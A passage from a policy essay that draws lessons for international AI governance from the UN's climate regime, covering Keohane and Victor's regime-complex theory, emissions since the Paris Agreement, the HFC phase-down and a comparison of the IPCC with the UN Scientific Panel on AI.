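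Radio shows that rules need some money to work, though not always much. In November 2025 the ITU's Board found that applications for satellite networks were still taking longer than the four months the treaty allows, and it worried that budget problems would leave too few staff to process them (ITU). The AI fund that the Advisory Body proposed could give agencies' standards some force, as vaccine buyers do, if it paid only for medical or educational software that had passed an independent test. Small suppliers would probably comply, but the fund might have no effect on a frontier developer, since such purchases would be a tiny part of its revenue.

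The comparison with health fails most clearly because reporting on AI would be less reciprocal. An outbreak can begin almost anywhere, so every government that promises to report gets a useful promise from all the others. Under a similar agreement on AI, the United States and China would file most of the reports and the rest of the world would mostly receive them, so those two governments would gain less from a universal rule than from a deal with each other.

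The comparison with radio fails because the Radio Regulations make the spectrum more valuable to every country by keeping transmitters from interfering with each other. Some AI rules could also benefit every country, such as standards that let agents work together safely. But a rule that delayed a powerful model until it passed a test would require a government to give up an advantage, at least temporarily, and to trust that its rivals were doing the same.

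## What the UN's climate record shows

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions requires the same kind of sacrifice as a strict rule on frontier AI. Each country bears the burden of its own cuts but shares the benefits with every other country. UN members have negotiated over emissions since the early 1990s, and Keohane and Victor developed the theory of regime complexes in more detail than anyone had before by studying those negotiations.

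### The climate institutions around 2010

Keohane and Victor's 2010 draft of *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* describes the institutions as they stood just after the Copenhagen summit of 2009. The most visible was the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty of 1992 that nearly every country has joined. Its Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for rich countries, but it set none for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Much else was going on around these two treaties:

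- Large economies met in clubs. The G20 agreed in 2009 to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, and the United States had started a forum that grew to 17 members.
- Pairs of countries made their own deals. One gave India access to nuclear fuel and technology, which Keohane and Victor expected to lower its emissions considerably.
- The World Bank ran funds for carbon trading, forests and adaptation.
- The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had, according to some studies, done more to limit warming gases than Kyoto.
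- California and a group of northeastern American states adopted emission limits of their own.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessed the science.

No single regime formed, partly because climate change is several problems at once. Limiting emissions, helping poor countries adapt and developing new technology call for different institutions, and different groups of countries want them. Governments with similar interests also preferred clubs, which could keep some benefits for their members. The EU had already built its own laws around Kyoto's targets, so it was reluctant to start again with a design that suited Washington. It is in a similar position on AI, because it passed a detailed law before most other governments had decided what they wanted.

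### Why a loose complex might do better

Keohane and Victor accepted that an effective comprehensive treaty would be better than a regime complex, but they objected to comparing real complexes with a treaty that governments would never agree to. The comprehensive treaties that governments could agree to were weak, and once in place they got in the way of alternatives.

The main example was Kyoto's system of carbon credits, which paid for projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two thirds or more of the credits represented no real cut. UNFCCC members found the system very hard to repair, and buyers had no rival system to use instead. Kazakhstan spent over a decade trying to gain the status it needed to enter the carbon market, but Kyoto's procedures kept it out.

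In a looser complex, countries could join different agreements at different speeds. Keohane and Victor also thought that only a complex could allow border taxes on goods from countries with weaker climate policies, because developing countries would veto such taxes in any universal treaty. They were right that developing countries would oppose such taxes. The EU has since introduced a border charge of this kind, and many developing countries complained about it at the November 2026 climate summit, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

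None of these benefits was automatic, and Keohane and Victor gave the institutions of 1997 to 2008 poor marks on all six of their criteria. (The draft's list has effectiveness where the published article has fairness.)

| Criterion | Keohane and Victor's complaint | Position since the 2015 Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Some economic competitors had no limits, so others had less reason to accept theirs | All parties are supposed to make pledges |
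| Accountability | Nobody could hold many states to anything | Pledges are public, but there are no penalties |
| Effectiveness | No credible means of securing compliance | Emissions grow more slowly, still without enforcement |
| Determinacy | No compulsory way to settle disputes | Each government chooses its own target |
| Sustainability | American dissatisfaction threatened the arrangement | It has continued despite American departures |
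| Epistemic quality | Rules had little effect and were hard to change | Members review progress every five years |

Keohane and Victor (2011) saw "little reason for optimism" that emissions would fall fast enough to stop warming at two degrees. They claimed only that a regime complex could do better than any comprehensive treaty governments were likely to accept.

### Emissions since the Paris Agreement

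The Paris Agreement combines the two models. It is a universal treaty under the UNFCCC, but each government writes its own pledge and the members then review the total. The draft reports that governments tried this "pledge and review" approach early on and dropped it. Keohane and Victor disagreed about the merits of the approach, so they took no joint position.

The results are mixed. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP: Opportunity has 'been lost'* (2026), which covers the latest assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Growth has slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016.

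| Measure | Pledges, if carried out | Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in emissions by 2030, from 2025 | Down 5–8% | Down 18% |
| Change in emissions by 2035, from 2025 | Down 11–15% | Down 45% |

When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for around 4°C of warming, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. UNEP now expects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

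Keohane and Victor's pessimism about two degrees therefore looks justified so far. Their preference for a complex is harder to judge. The drop in projected warming from 4°C to 2.8°C overstates what the treaty achieved, because the old forecasts expected fossil fuels to grow faster than they did. Solar and wind power also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, according to the UNEP text reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but many of those are national policies that governments might have adopted without the Paris Agreement.

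The draft suggested that new technology could change the problem by making it profitable to move first, and solar power is a good example. If AI is similar, safety rules will spread more easily once complying takes little time or money. A developer that can run a reliable test in a day has much less reason to resist it than one that needs a month.

The central negotiations are going badly. The November 2026 summit in Antalya was the longest in the history of the UN climate talks and ended without its main agreement (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, blame the EU for threatening to walk out.

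Members also failed to agree in Antalya on how the UNFCCC should make decisions. Its rules of procedure are still a draft after three decades. Keohane and Victor explained that adopting voting rules required unanimity and that oil exporters refused to agree.

Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries backed a goal for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. A growing number also backed plans for moving away from fossil fuels. Governments that could not get what they wanted in the negotiations found partners elsewhere, which is how a complex is supposed to work. But signing a goal is easy, and it will be years before anyone can tell whether these coalitions cut emissions.

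### How long it took to deal with hydrofluorocarbons

The long conflict between the ozone and climate treaties over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are strong greenhouse gases, is easier to understand as a sequence:

- **1987:** Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners later turn to HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer.
- **1990:** The IPCC's first report estimates that, tonne for tonne, a common HFC warms the planet over a thousand times as much as carbon dioxide.
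- **1997:** The Kyoto Protocol includes HFCs among the gases that rich countries must limit.
- **2005:** The IPCC and the Montreal Protocol's technical advisers publish a joint report on the problem.
- **2009:** Micronesia and Mauritius propose using the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. The United States, Canada and Mexico follow with a similar plan.
- **2016:** Governments agree to the phase-down in Kigali, Rwanda. (Cihon and colleagues print the year as 2015.)
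- **2019:** The Kigali Amendment takes effect.

Scientists identified the conflict within about three years. Almost two decades then passed before any government formally proposed to fix it through the ozone treaty, and agreement took another seven years. More monitoring would not have helped much, because the people in charge already knew about the conflict.

Each treaty had its own purpose. Ozone officials wanted to get rid of the older chemicals quickly, and HFCs were ready to use. Climate negotiators had grouped HFCs with carbon dioxide and set limits only for rich countries. India argued for years that HFCs did not harm the ozone layer and therefore belonged in the climate talks, where it had no binding limit. The 2010 draft describes how some governments, frustrated with the UNFCCC, had begun to look to the Montreal Protocol for cuts in such gases. This forum shopping eventually solved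 the problem.

A complex can therefore correct itself, but this one had unusual advantages. The Montreal Protocol already had nearly universal membership, a fund for developing countries and restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. Chemical companies had newer refrigerants to sell. No UN agency has comparable tools for AI, so governments frustrated with one forum would have no strong treaty to move the problem to.

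Cihon and colleagues cite this case as an example of the harm done by having no central authority. The harm was real but somewhat smaller than it looks. The chemicals that HFCs replaced were also greenhouse gases, in many cases stronger ones, so the switch helped the climate at first. A single environmental agency in 1987 might well have made the same choice, though it would probably have revised it sooner.

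That pace would be far too slow for frontier AI. OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, less than seven years before the end of 2026. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion a little over 29 years before.

Correcting a mistake late also does more good with HFCs than it might with AI. The most widely used HFC breaks down in the atmosphere in about 14 years, so the damage fades once people stop releasing it. Suppose UN agencies encouraged poorer countries to use downloadable AI models because these cost little and do not depend on a foreign company. If one such model later proved dangerous, the agencies could change their advice within weeks, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

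### The IPCC and the Scientific Panel

Governments have a much smaller part in the work of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI than in that of the IPCC.

| | IPCC | Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Governments and other organizations nominate authors; leaders elected by governments select them | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
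| Approval of the text | Governments approve the summaries for policymakers | The experts themselves |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | One year, with shorter briefs in between |
| Route to negotiators | UNFCCC meetings and the review of national pledges | The Global Dialogue |

Tony Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that scientists stop trusting such a body's findings if governments interfere too much, but that governments may ignore the findings if they have no part in the work. The IPCC lets governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries, while the experts remain responsible for the evidence.

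Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports sentence by sentence, so they cannot easily dismiss them in later negotiations. This has given the IPCC influence. Keating (2026) notes in *Q&A*, a Carbon Brief explainer, that the IPCC's 2013 and 2014 reports have been credited with informing the temperature goal in the Paris Agreement.

But governments can also use their role to cause delay. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree on when the IPCC should publish its next three main reports. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting, some want all three in time for the next Paris Agreement review, which ends in late 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come later.

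There is some case for waiting. The IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, and developing countries say they need more time to review drafts. Bomzan (2026) writes in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that the technical part of the review finishes in June 2028. Even on the fastest schedules under discussion, only the first of the three reports would be out by then. Still, a Pacific island envoy called the delay a "travesty", and governments that sell or burn a lot of fossil fuel have an obvious reason to prefer a review without the latest evidence.

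Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a 2027 budget, without which the IPCC would have lost its authority to spend at the end of the year. They put off talks on the reports' timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair had warned that governments would have to decide before the end of 2026 for all three reports to be published by the end of 2028. If he was right, they can no longer meet that deadline.

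No government can delay a report by the AI Panel in this way, which is a large advantage in a field that changes within months. But it also means that no government has agreed to the findings. Governments still have a blunter form of control, which is to decline to continue the Panel at the 2027 review.

Governments contested the Panel's independence from the start. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a bigger say in nominating the Panel's members and a limited channel for governments to give it administrative guidance. Richer countries firmly opposed any such channel. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries' bloc, so his account may favor its position, but the request was modest by the IPCC's standards.

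Agreement was much wider on keeping the Panel free of the large technology companies. But four of its 40 members have their main job at a large American technology firm, and Oweke doubts that the Panel can shield its experts from company influence. The complaint that the Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident shifted blame from the company to the model would be easier to dismiss if no member worked for such a firm. However, much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside these companies, and a panel without anyone from industry might miss things. The four members cannot outvote the other 36, but they could have disproportionate influence on subjects that few others know well.

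Governments also wanted protection from the UN itself. Oweke says UN bodies compete for shrinking donor money, fight over mandates and sometimes give governments self-serving advice about the rules. Member states therefore declined to make the UN's digital technology office solely responsible for supporting the Panel, and limited the UN to administrative help.

His most useful criticism is about procedure. The IPCC's members decide its rules on conflicts of interest and on how it prepares and approves reports. The resolution that created the AI Panel included no process for deciding the Panel's rules, because governments could not agree on one and wanted to finish. The Panel's short briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The Panel could fix some of this without giving governments a veto, for example by publishing drafts for comment and then publishing its replies.

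### Whether AI has a centre to build around

Roberts and colleagues draw an encouraging lesson from climate policy. They say the emphasis shifted after Copenhagen from one central regime to action at many levels, including by cities and companies, with the IPCC's work as a shared source of information. They think climate negotiators wasted decades before accepting this approach and that AI policymakers should not repeat the mistake. They concede that governments and companies can break climate pledges, but cite research finding that the boldest pledges have also been the most credible.

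They also see limits to the comparison, because AI involves more rivalry between states and more disagreement about values, and it lacks the decades of scientific cooperation that the IPCC could build on. Their optimism about climate also needs qualifying. A credible pledge may still be too small, and UNEP's figures show that the pledges are too small in total.

A further objection is that climate policy always kept a central treaty process. The Copenhagen summit led to the Paris Agreement, another universal treaty under the same convention. Cities and companies can now measure their climate targets against a goal that governments agreed. *Order out of Chaos*, a study of rules for managing carbon, used network analysis and found that public rules were the "clear anchor" for private ones. Without public rules, the many private schemes might have had much less in common.

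Keohane and Victor wanted to keep the UNFCCC for similar reasons. They saw it as an umbrella body that would set standards for reporting emissions, host broad negotiations and perhaps ask technical bodies for information. They thought it too broad and inflexible for deep commitments, which they left to smaller groups.

The Global Dialogue provides a place for broad discussion of AI, and the Scientific Panel provides evidence. But there is no convention on AI, no agreed goal and no duty to report. There is also no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which lets cities, companies and countries add up their emissions on the same scale. The UN agencies' guidance on AI therefore has much less connecting it than climate policy did, even in the years when Keohane and Victor rated climate policy poorly.

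The objection is weaker as an argument for a powerful central body. The UNFCCC has never had much enforcement power, and its consensus rule has often been an obstacle. It mainly supplied a common goal and common accounts, and a short agreement could provide something similar for AI.

Governments have built such a centre quickly before. They founded the IPCC in 1988 and signed the UNFCCC four years later. On the same timeline, the AI Panel, created in 2025, would be followed by a comparable treaty in 2029. The United States ratified the UNFCCC within months of its adoption, but the current American administration is leaving that treaty and rejects global governance of AI.
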